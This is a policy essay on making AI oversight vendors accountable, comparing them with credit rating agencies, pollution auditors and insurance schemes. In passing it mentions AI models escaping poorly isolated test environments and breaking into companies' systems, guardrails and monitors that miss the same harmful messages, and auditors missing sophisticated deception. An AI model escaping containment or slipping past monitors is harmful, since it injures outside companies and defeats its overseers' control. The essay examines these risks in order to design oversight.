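The defence that ratings are protected speech is weaker when an agency rates a private deal for a small group of investors or helps design the product it rates, as *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) describes. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected this defence for one privately sold investment vehicle because the agencies had not addressed its ratings to the public. The case later settled.

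CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, also sued in 2009, over triple-A ratings of privately sold securities. A state appeals court found that the fund would probably succeed in its claim for negligent misrepresentation. Two agencies then settled for a total of $255 million, according to Allen & Overy's *First German decision holding credit rating agency liable to investors* (2020).

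### Bathurst: S&P on trial in Australia

The most detailed judgment on a bad rating comes from Australia. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented a product whose investors in effect sold insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. It could take on risk of up to 15 times the amount invested and was designed to take on more risk after losses, which ABN Amro compared to a gambler doubling the bet after losing. If the value fell to 10% of the original investment, the product closed and investors lost the other 90%.

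ABN Amro wanted a triple-A rating for a financial product and hired S&P to provide one. S&P simulated the product's performance, generally 100,000 times, and a triple-A rating required fewer than 728 failures. The Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012) explains how the product passed.

The result depended heavily on volatility, or how sharply the price of the insurance moved. ABN Amro wrongly told S&P in five written messages that the average volatility had been 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the figure but didn't. Justice Jayne Jagot found that without this error S&P could not reasonably have rated the product triple-A.

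S&P also had to assume how long the price of the insurance would stay low. A low price was bad for the product, which passed if the low price lasted one year but failed if it lasted two. S&P assumed one year, and the judge found no rational basis for that choice except that it produced the desired rating.

By October 2006 S&P had decided that it should assume a volatility of 25%. Rembrandt 2006-3, a new version of the product, would have failed at that level. S&P rated it triple-A anyway on 31 October without running the model, because it treated the notes as a copy of an earlier version. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings wrote that they "had nothing to do with the model".

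Local Government Financial Services, an investment firm that served councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of these notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. The notes collapsed in October 2008, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money. The firm had already lost nearly A$16 million on notes it kept.

The judge held S&P liable even though it had called its rating an opinion. She held that a triple-A rating conveyed that S&P considered the notes extremely safe and had reached this view carefully and on reasonable grounds. She found that neither was true and that S&P knew this. She made S&P, ABN Amro and the investment firm each responsible for a third of the councils' losses, and divided the firm's own loss equally between S&P and ABN Amro. Including a share of a related settlement, S&P's part came to roughly A$14 million before interest and costs.

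Three appeal judges unanimously upheld S&P's liability in 2014, as Jones Day reports in *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). S&P had no contract with the councils and didn't know their names. But it owed them a duty of care because it knew potential investors would rely on its rating, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability applies less here, because investors can't lose more on an issue of notes than they paid for it.

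The ruling may not help every investor. The law firm CMS thinks claimants would find it much harder to establish a duty of care if they could assess the risk themselves or if the product were simpler (*Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*). S&P's conduct was also unusually bad, so an evaluator that made an honest mistake would be in a stronger position.

### The American settlements

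The US government avoided most of the argument about opinions by suing S&P over what it had said about itself. In February 2013 the Justice Department accused S&P of defrauding investors by claiming that its ratings were objective and independent when it had let business concerns influence them. S&P replied that such claims were "puffery", vague boasting that no reasonable investor would rely on. This argument was awkward because S&P's business depended on investors trusting it, and the judge rejected it.

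In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for almost $864 million. Neither admitted breaking the law, but each agreed to a statement of facts. In its statement, Moody's acknowledged that it had rated some products by more lenient standards than it had published.

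The two settlements total about $2.24 billion, a little over a third of what the three agencies earned in 2007. They punished the agencies years after the crisis and did not establish how careful a rater has to be. They resemble the Federal Trade Commission's cases against Evolv and Workado, where the vendors had made marketing claims that the government could prove false.

### A liability rule that stopped the market

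Congress tried to make private lawsuits against rating agencies easier in the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform that became law in July 2010. An investor who sues an agency for securities fraud must allege a guilty state of mind, and under the Act it is enough to allege that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. This standard is still demanding, but it covers how the agency did its work as well as what it believed.

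Another provision, section 939G, removed an exemption that had protected agencies from liability as "experts". This put them in the same position as an accountant whose audit appears in the registration statement that a company files with the SEC when it offers securities to the public. The accountant has to consent to the audit's use and can be liable for a material misstatement unless they prove that they investigated reasonably.

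The agencies refused to consent to the use of their ratings in registration statements. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave the ratings out, but SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, which are backed by pools of loans such as car loans, to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. These issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, and the market for new public issues froze, as Dimitrov and colleagues describe. Within days, the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the disclosure requirement for these securities for six months, and they later extended this indefinitely.

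The agencies' concern was reasonable, because a rating is a forecast and can turn out wrong even after careful work. But expert liability allows a defence of reasonable investigation, so their refusal also shows that they were reluctant to rely on that defence. They were able to refuse because issuers had no alternative.

### Europe's little-used right to sue

In 2013 the EU gave investors and issuers a direct right to claim damages from agencies. Under Article 35a of the Credit Rating Agencies Regulation, quoted in Bob Wessels' *Liability of credit rating agencies* (2021), an agency is liable if it breaks one of the rules listed in an annex and the breach affects a rating and causes the claimant damage. The agency must have broken the rule intentionally or with gross negligence, so an ordinary careless mistake is not enough.

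Investors must also prove that they reasonably relied on the rating. That could be hard for a bank or fund, since the same Regulation requires financial institutions to make their own assessments and not to rely mechanically on ratings. Article 35a voids any total exclusion of liability but leaves the meaning of "gross negligence", "damage" and "reasonably relied" to national law (ESMA, *Article 35a Civil liability*). In *Credit rating agency liability in Europe*, Verheij (2021) therefore had to compare Dutch, French, German and English law to work out what the provision meant.

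Allen & Overy wrote in 2020 that the new rules had so far led to few decisions, and no major award under Article 35a appears to have followed. In February 2018, an appeal court in Düsseldorf rejected a claim by investors in a company's bonds because the agency had rated the company but not its bonds, according to the German law firm ADVANT Beiten. Critics thought the court should have asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the rule.

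German investors did better under older national law. In May 2020 a Berlin court held an agency liable for rating a bond A when the company that issued it was rated only CCC. The bond's only security was a ship, which the agency had valued above the figure in the company's own accounts. The court found a "contract-like" relationship between the agency and the buyers, partly because the agency knew the size of the bond issue and therefore the most it could owe. The court required only ordinary negligence to hold the agency liable. The agency appealed. A year earlier, another chamber of the same court had found no carelessness in the same rating.

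### Did more liability improve the ratings?

Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether Dodd-Frank improved credit ratings. They compared rating announcements from before and after the law passed, adjusting for differences in the companies' finances. Their sample was 26,625 announcements for American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding bonds from financial companies.

After the reform, the odds that a bond got a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times higher. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative-grade rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times higher. Markets also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

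The study's explanation is that investors sue an agency that rated a failed company too highly, but nobody sues over a low rating for a company that survives. Agencies therefore lower ratings to protect themselves, and investors learn to ignore some downgrades. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guard their reputations more carefully where they face less competition.

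The finding on false warnings adds little to the finding that ratings were lower. Very few speculative-grade bonds default within a year. For those just below investment grade, Fitch's historical rate was about 1%, according to Coval and colleagues. Almost any speculative-grade rating therefore counts as a false warning, so lower ratings lead to more of them. Results were similar with a two-year period and a lower rating threshold, but these changes only partly address the problem. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study also can't show whether the reform reduced the more dangerous error of giving an investment-grade rating to a bond that soon defaults.

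Another objection is that the "before" period includes the financial crisis. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 downgrades from 2003 to 2014 and treated the crisis as a separate period. Prices reacted most to downgrades during the crisis, which would make ratings in any later period look less informative by comparison.

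Researchers found that ratings of simple companies were more informative after the reform than before the crisis. Before the crisis, these companies' bonds fell by about 0.5% after a downgrade. After the reform, they fell by 0.73% to 0.96%. Ratings of complex companies, such as banks and firms with many lines of business, did not improve. The researchers favour the explanation that investigating a complex company costs too much for the new penalties to make it worthwhile.

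Dimitrov and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by adjusting for economic conditions and running the same tests around the 2001 recession. Ratings became lower then too, without a comparable reform, but markets did not react less to downgrades. This supports their finding about lost information better than their finding about lower ratings. Treating the crisis separately still gives a more convincing comparison, but neither study can isolate the effect of liability, because Dodd-Frank also removed many of the rules that required ratings.

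Later work found other drawbacks. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* reports that agencies assigned ratings more uniformly after the reform, so companies with the same rating had more similar risks, but that these more mechanical ratings lost some information. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated ones, apparently because they feared another downgrade. None of these studies shows conclusively what happened to ratings of mortgage products, which had caused most of the trouble.

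### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

AI companies choose and pay commercial testers such as Irregular, much as issuers choose and pay rating agencies, and this is the closest similarity between the two industries. Dodd-Frank did little to change how rating agencies are chosen and paid (Insurance Journal, 2011), so they still had an incentive to please issuers but faced more penalties for doing so. Some AI evaluators are non-profits or government bodies, which weakens the comparison, but even they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

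The Bathurst case also involved mistakes that an AI evaluator could easily make. S&P accepted a client's number without checking it, and an evaluator could accept a developer's description of a model's training in the same way. S&P also reused an old result for a new product. The EU's Code of Practice allows something similar by letting a company skip outside evaluation of a model that is similarly safe to one that has already passed. This avoids unnecessary work if the two models are alike, but someone has to check that they are.

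The comparison is weakest on legal reliance. American banks had to consult ratings and needed less capital for highly rated assets. No comparable rule requires banks to use only AI models that an evaluator has approved, or rewards them for doing so. A bad evaluation therefore can't yet mislead a whole market as a bad triple-A rating did. That could change if regulators, insurers or large buyers started to require a pass from an approved evaluator.

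The markets for credit ratings and AI evaluations are both concentrated. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all corporate bonds, and Irregular tested models for at least four major AI companies, so one firm's mistake could affect many customers. But AI evaluators have much less power than the rating agencies had in 2010. If an evaluator refused to let an AI company cite its report, the company could usually release the model anyway. The asset-backed market froze because one rule required ratings and another made it risky for agencies to supply them. A law that required outside evaluations and also made evaluators liable could cause the same problem.

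Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that governments tended to be more involved in concentrated industries and where outsiders could suffer serious harm. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. Their study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work.

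Correlation matters for AI safeguards as well. If a guardrail and a separate monitor each miss 5% of harmful messages and their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful messages will get past both. With a correlation of 0.2, that share rises to 1.2%, nearly five times as much. Two tools trained on similar examples may well miss the same messages, so an evaluator that tests each tool separately and multiplies the miss rates is repeating the agencies' mistake of assuming too little correlation.

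Errors are much easier to see in credit ratings than in AI evaluations. Agencies grade thousands of bonds on a common scale, and everyone eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so researchers can count the downgrades of 2006 and argue about whether a reform helped. AI evaluators have no common scale, the models change, and a dangerous ability that a test missed may stay hidden until someone uses it. The breaches during Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months even though the transcripts existed. Evaluators may therefore escape blame for bad work for longer than the agencies did, and lawmakers would have less evidence for judging a new liability rule.

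Unlike investors who lost money on a bad rating, a company hacked by an AI model or a patient harmed by a chatbot may never have heard of the evaluator. Every liability rule that investors used against the agencies required them to have relied on a rating or bought the rated product, so copying those rules would do little for people who had done neither.

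## Choosing rules for oversight vendors

Anyone drafting a law for oversight vendors has to consider how to prevent failures as well as how to pay for them. The law could change who picks and pays the auditor, license the vendors, put the most important ones under a supervisor, protect developers that pass an approved check, or make vendors liable and require them to carry insurance. Other industries have tried versions of most of these.

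### Change who picks and pays the auditor

Like rating agencies, AI testers have a reason to please the customers who choose and pay them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used credits from OpenAI. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

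*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers began with the regulator in 2009. It covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

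Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms signing up.

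The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

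The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show which rule had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus started, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also doubt that some of the rules would work alone. For example, central payment would do little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor.

3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them three years later. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factories nor the regulator can choose them.

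Assigning testers at random would be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, but only a few organisations can test the newest models, so a random draw might often produce the same tester. Developers would also object to giving an unreleased model to a firm they hadn't vetted. A regulator could reduce that problem by vetting a shortlist and drawing from it. Re-checks need far fewer firms, since two competent testers can repeat some of each other's work. If each report had a 20% chance of being re-checked, a tester that faked ten reports would have an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check.

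Re-checks may not catch mistakes in AI testing, because two testers that use the same methods may both miss the same dangerous ability. A second pollution reading, by contrast, shows what is coming out of the chimney. A regulator would do better to start with guardrails. It could keep a private set of harmful and harmless messages, assign a tester at random and publish the error rates. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a central fund.

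### Accredit or license the vendors

An authority that licenses vendors can set minimum standards and remove firms that do bad work. Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors. Every audit system they surveyed, in fields from finance to health care, gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often struggle to get. A board could therefore help honest auditors get this access, in addition to disciplining dishonest ones.

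The British government was more cautious in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It thought it was too early to accredit AI assurance firms because the standards for judging them were immature. It planned to start with the people who do the work, bringing together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These could later support professional certification.

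The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has also studied what auditors need to become a profession. Its *Code & Conduct* (2024) examined a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors told the institute that they had trouble getting data and that they interpreted the law's unclear definitions differently. Licensing these auditors would have fixed these problems only if the licence came with a common method and a right to the data.

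American states have moved faster. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three approaches from 2026. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors, and California created a register and banned unregistered firms from conducting AI audits. These laws are about auditors, so it isn't clear that a company that sells a guardrail to a bank would need to register.

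Gujarat's experience is also a good argument against relying on licensing alone. Its auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They still filed many false reports because hardly anyone checked. TÜV, which approved PIP's breast implants, was also an officially designated notified body.

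Supporters of licensing can reply that the authority should inspect the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new body would write standards, accredit auditors, examine their work and revoke credentials.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of inspection works. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign accounting firms that the American board could inspect with firms in countries that barred its inspections. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But accountants have had generations to agree on what a good audit looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals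 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A licensing board could therefore end up enforcing tests that don't measure what they should.

### Say how deep the audit must go

A law that requires an "independent audit" leaves open whether the auditor spends three weeks with a chatbot or three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits, and give very rough cost estimates.

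| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor uses | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper tests, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
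| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, was achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If a legislator required AAL-4 now, nobody could supply it.

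The independence rules get stricter at higher levels. At every level, payment must not depend on the result, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Audit firms should disclose their financial ties, keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for a market with so few customers. From AAL-2, people who move between auditors and AI companies would face cooling-off periods. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At AAL-4, the separate audit teams must have "no shared dependencies", so that one faulty tool can't mislead all of them.

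The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These organisations test or insure AI and could gain work from the recommendations, which is a reason to examine the proposed levels carefully. However, few people outside such organisations know enough to write the levels.

The proposal also focuses mainly on developers rather than their vendors. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor conducting an AAL-1 audit of a model could easily make this error when the developer uses an outside tester, because the auditor might never look at the tester's network. A law could close that gap by requiring the audit to cover any vendor that tests the developer's models with safeguards removed.

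### Supervise the most important vendors directly

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU financial authorities supervise some technology companies as well as the banks that use them. The authorities choose which suppliers to supervise by looking at how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important institutions depend on it and how easily those institutions could switch. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

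The lead supervisor can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier doesn't cooperate with an investigation, the supervisor can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It can't fine a supplier just for ignoring a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using the service.

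The EU supervises sustainability raters, which grade companies on matters such as pollution and working conditions, somewhat as it supervises credit rating agencies. Since July 2026, a regulation has required raters operating in the EU to be authorised or otherwise approved, with lighter temporary rules for small firms. A rater must publish information about its methods and manage conflicts of interest, and it generally can't sell consulting from the same legal entity. The European Securities and Markets Authority can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover or withdraw its authorisation. The regulation does not prescribe a rating method, so it could be a model for AI evaluation, where methods are still changing.

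Both sets of rules are too new to show whether supervision prevents failures. The best argument for them is that, in the TSB case, a supervisor with direct powers could at least have ordered the sister company that ran the banking platform to fix it. A supervisor could also compare what went wrong at different customers, which no single customer can do.

DORA probably would not cover most oversight vendors. A bank can replace its guardrail more easily than its cloud provider, and Irregular's main customers are AI companies, not banks. A new law would therefore need its own threshold. It could cover any firm that tests unreleased models for three or more frontier developers, regardless of revenue.

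Small vendors will object that only large companies can afford to deal with a supervisor, and some might stop at two customers to avoid supervision. Lighter reporting rules would lower this cost. A law could also count only tests that could harm outsiders, such as hacking exercises, so that a firm testing a model's politeness wouldn't have to explain its network settings to the supervisor. The supervisor would still need staff who understood the tests, and would compete with AI companies to hire them.

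### Protect developers that pass an approved check

Another way to get developers to accept outside checks is to offer them legal protection in return. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against liability, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

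The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) makes a strong case against granting developers immunity, because it gives them less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that weren't their fault. The analysis also notes that the bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and believed that only a handful of organisations were qualified. Under the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers both opposed it.

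Fathom argues in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that laws requiring developers to publish safety plans leave them "grading their own homework". It compares an approved verifier to an independent crash test. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, Reason Foundation liked the bill's voluntary design but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify companies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was promoting similar bills in other states by October 2025.

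California removed the immunity before passing the law. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later version in which a commission would have written both a minimum standard and an advanced one, but that was also dropped. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under that text, a state agency must set up a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" and suspending them over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Developers don't have to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

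This is much better for injured people than the original bill, because a court can consider the audit without having to dismiss the claim. But it gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit, and it still lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

The final law also does less about oversight vendors than the 2025 bill, which would have had certifiers check both developers and "security vendors" (firms that test AI systems for developers or certifiers). The final law covers firms that audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only runs hacking tests may fall outside it, and a guardrail vendor almost certainly does.

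#### The federal bills

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to ML Strategies. It would require outside audits and override state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that the head of a federal AI centre would license and oversee the verifiers who carry out the audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that large developers would need two audits a year and that the verifiers would get a liability shield.

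*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, followed in July. In December, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Trahan had revised the bill and that it would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has passed neither bill.

#### Closing the gap or moving it

Shielding verifiers from liability is reasonable because a firm that could lose everything over one mistaken report may refuse to audit frontier models. But if the law also protected developers because a verifier had approved their models, an injured person might be unable to recover damages from either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

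A drafter who wants to reward verification can avoid this by making the protection partial. For example, a certificate could create a presumption that the developer was careful, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The presumption would apply only to risks the verifier had tested, and would lapse when the developer changed the system significantly. The developer could rely on it only if the verifier remained liable for its own carelessness and had insurance to cover that liability. Brundage and colleagues similarly want any protection for auditors to depend on good practice and to avoid leaving a liability gap.

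### Make vendors liable and insured

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined when the law should punish people for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. A gatekeeper can stop it by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense under four conditions:

- Penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter enough serious misconduct.
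- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse.
- Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more lenient one.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

AI evaluators often don't meet the third condition, because a developer can usually release a model without their approval or hire a different evaluator. A guardrail vendor can block a message, but its customer can switch the guardrail off. Gatekeeper liability would therefore work better if the law also required developers to get an evaluator's approval before release, though that combination froze the American market for asset-backed securities in 2010.

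Kraakman's conditions matter less when the vendor causes the harm itself, as when a tester connects a hacking exercise to the internet. Unlike an accountant who misses someone else's fraud, the tester causes harm through its own actions, so ordinary negligence law offers a better reason to hold it liable.

#### When liability makes a vendor careful

Suppose that a precaution costs *c* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a loss *L* by *d*. It is worth taking if *dL* > *c*. But a vendor can't pay more than its assets *A*, which therefore work like a liability cap. It has a financial reason to take the precaution only if

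*d* × min(*L*, *A*) > *c*.

If an annual network check costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents $750,000 of expected losses a year. A vendor with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the check would save it only $75,000. The vendor wouldn't pay for the check, even if the law made it liable for the full $50 million.

Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer charges careless vendors more. The check could then reduce the vendor's premium by about $750,000. If the insurer can't tell who is careful, every vendor pays the same, and the insurance may weaken their incentive to be careful.

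The best evidence that private insurance can reduce risk comes from underground fuel tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% after a US state closed its public cleanup fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Those insurers could charge more for older and riskier tanks, and they had many past leaks to learn from. Insurers know much less about AI guardrails, and some now exclude AI from their policies.

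#### When vendors leave or become overcautious

Even after the network check, the vendor in the example would face expected losses of $250,000 a year, and the insurer would add its own costs. If the vendor made $200,000 a year in profit, it would have to raise its prices or close. Closing might be the right outcome if customers wouldn't pay the full cost of its tests. But if the tests prevent much larger harms to the public, losing the tests could make people less safe. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a careful vendor owes nothing, at least if courts can recognise careful work.

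Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of care. Suppose the bank's guardrail vendor has to pay for every harmful message the guardrail misses but not for false alarms. The vendor could make the guardrail more sensitive, so that it catches 98% of harmful messages instead of 95% but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. With a million messages a month, the bank would have 30 fewer misses and about 40,000 more false alarms. Rating agencies may have reacted similarly to the Dodd-Frank Act by giving lower ratings.

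A law could instead make vendors strictly liable only for failures they alone control, such as an untested update or an open test network, and require proof of carelessness for ordinary misses. Compulsory insurance could start at a modest amount and rise as insurers gain experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start with their own purchasing, by requiring frontier AI companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The same condition could apply to oversight vendors.

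### One misconfiguration, four developers

Suppose a vendor runs 50 test environments for four AI developers and accidentally leaves five environments connected to the internet. Models from all four developers get out and break into nine companies' systems. Each of the nine companies spends $1 million on investigation and repairs. The case resembles the Irregular breaches, but the numbers are invented.

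| Option | Would it prevent the breaches? | Would it help the nine companies recover their money? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central payment, with re-checks | Re-checks might; the rest would do little | No |
| Licensing | Yes, if vendors must prove isolation before every test | No |
| Direct supervision | Perhaps, if inspectors test the network | Indirectly, by getting the evidence |
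| Protection for verified developers | Only if verifiers examine outside testers | No, and it could block claims against developers |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Perhaps, if the insurer checks the network | Yes, up to the policy limit |

Changing who pays would do little here, because the vendor didn't know about the fault. A re-checker who tried to reach the internet from ten of the 50 environments, chosen at random, would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five that were open. Checking all 50 would be better, and software could do it cheaply before each test. Gujarat's regulator re-checked only a sample because sending engineers to factories is expensive.

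A licensing rule could make that check compulsory. Anthropic already asks outside testers for something similar, but a licence would also bind vendors whose customers don't ask for it. Enforcement could be awkward, though, because if the authority suspended the vendor, four developers would lose their tester at once. They might delay their own safety tests or press the authority to overlook the violation.

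A supervisor might not have discovered the real breaches much sooner. A duty to warn other customers would have saved only a few days, because the long delay came before anyone noticed the breaches. Supervision would have been more useful afterwards, when a supervisor could have demanded the network settings and contracts, made sure every breached organisation was told, and published an account that didn't depend on what each company chose to disclose.

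Legal protection for verified developers would probably have no effect if it covered only released models. If it also covered tests, the nine companies could lose their claims against the developers, which have far more money than the vendor. The vendor might also be an approved verifier and assess the same developers that pay for its tests.

Liability with compulsory insurance is the only one of the five that would directly pay the nine companies. The law would have to let them recover purely financial losses, because many courts would otherwise reject their claims. It would also have to set a high enough insurance limit. If the vendor had $5 million of cover for the year, each company would get about 56% of its loss. One fault can affect every customer's tests at once, so the minimum cover should rise with the number of developers a vendor serves.

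For this failure, lawmakers could get most of the benefit by requiring an isolation check before each test, requiring vendors to carry insurance, and letting third parties sue them. None of these rules requires a regulator to decide how dangerous a model is. It is harder to write rules for a guardrail that misses a message at a bank, because no single check can show that it will catch the next one. In that case, randomly assigned accuracy tests would probably do more good than awarding damages for every miss.
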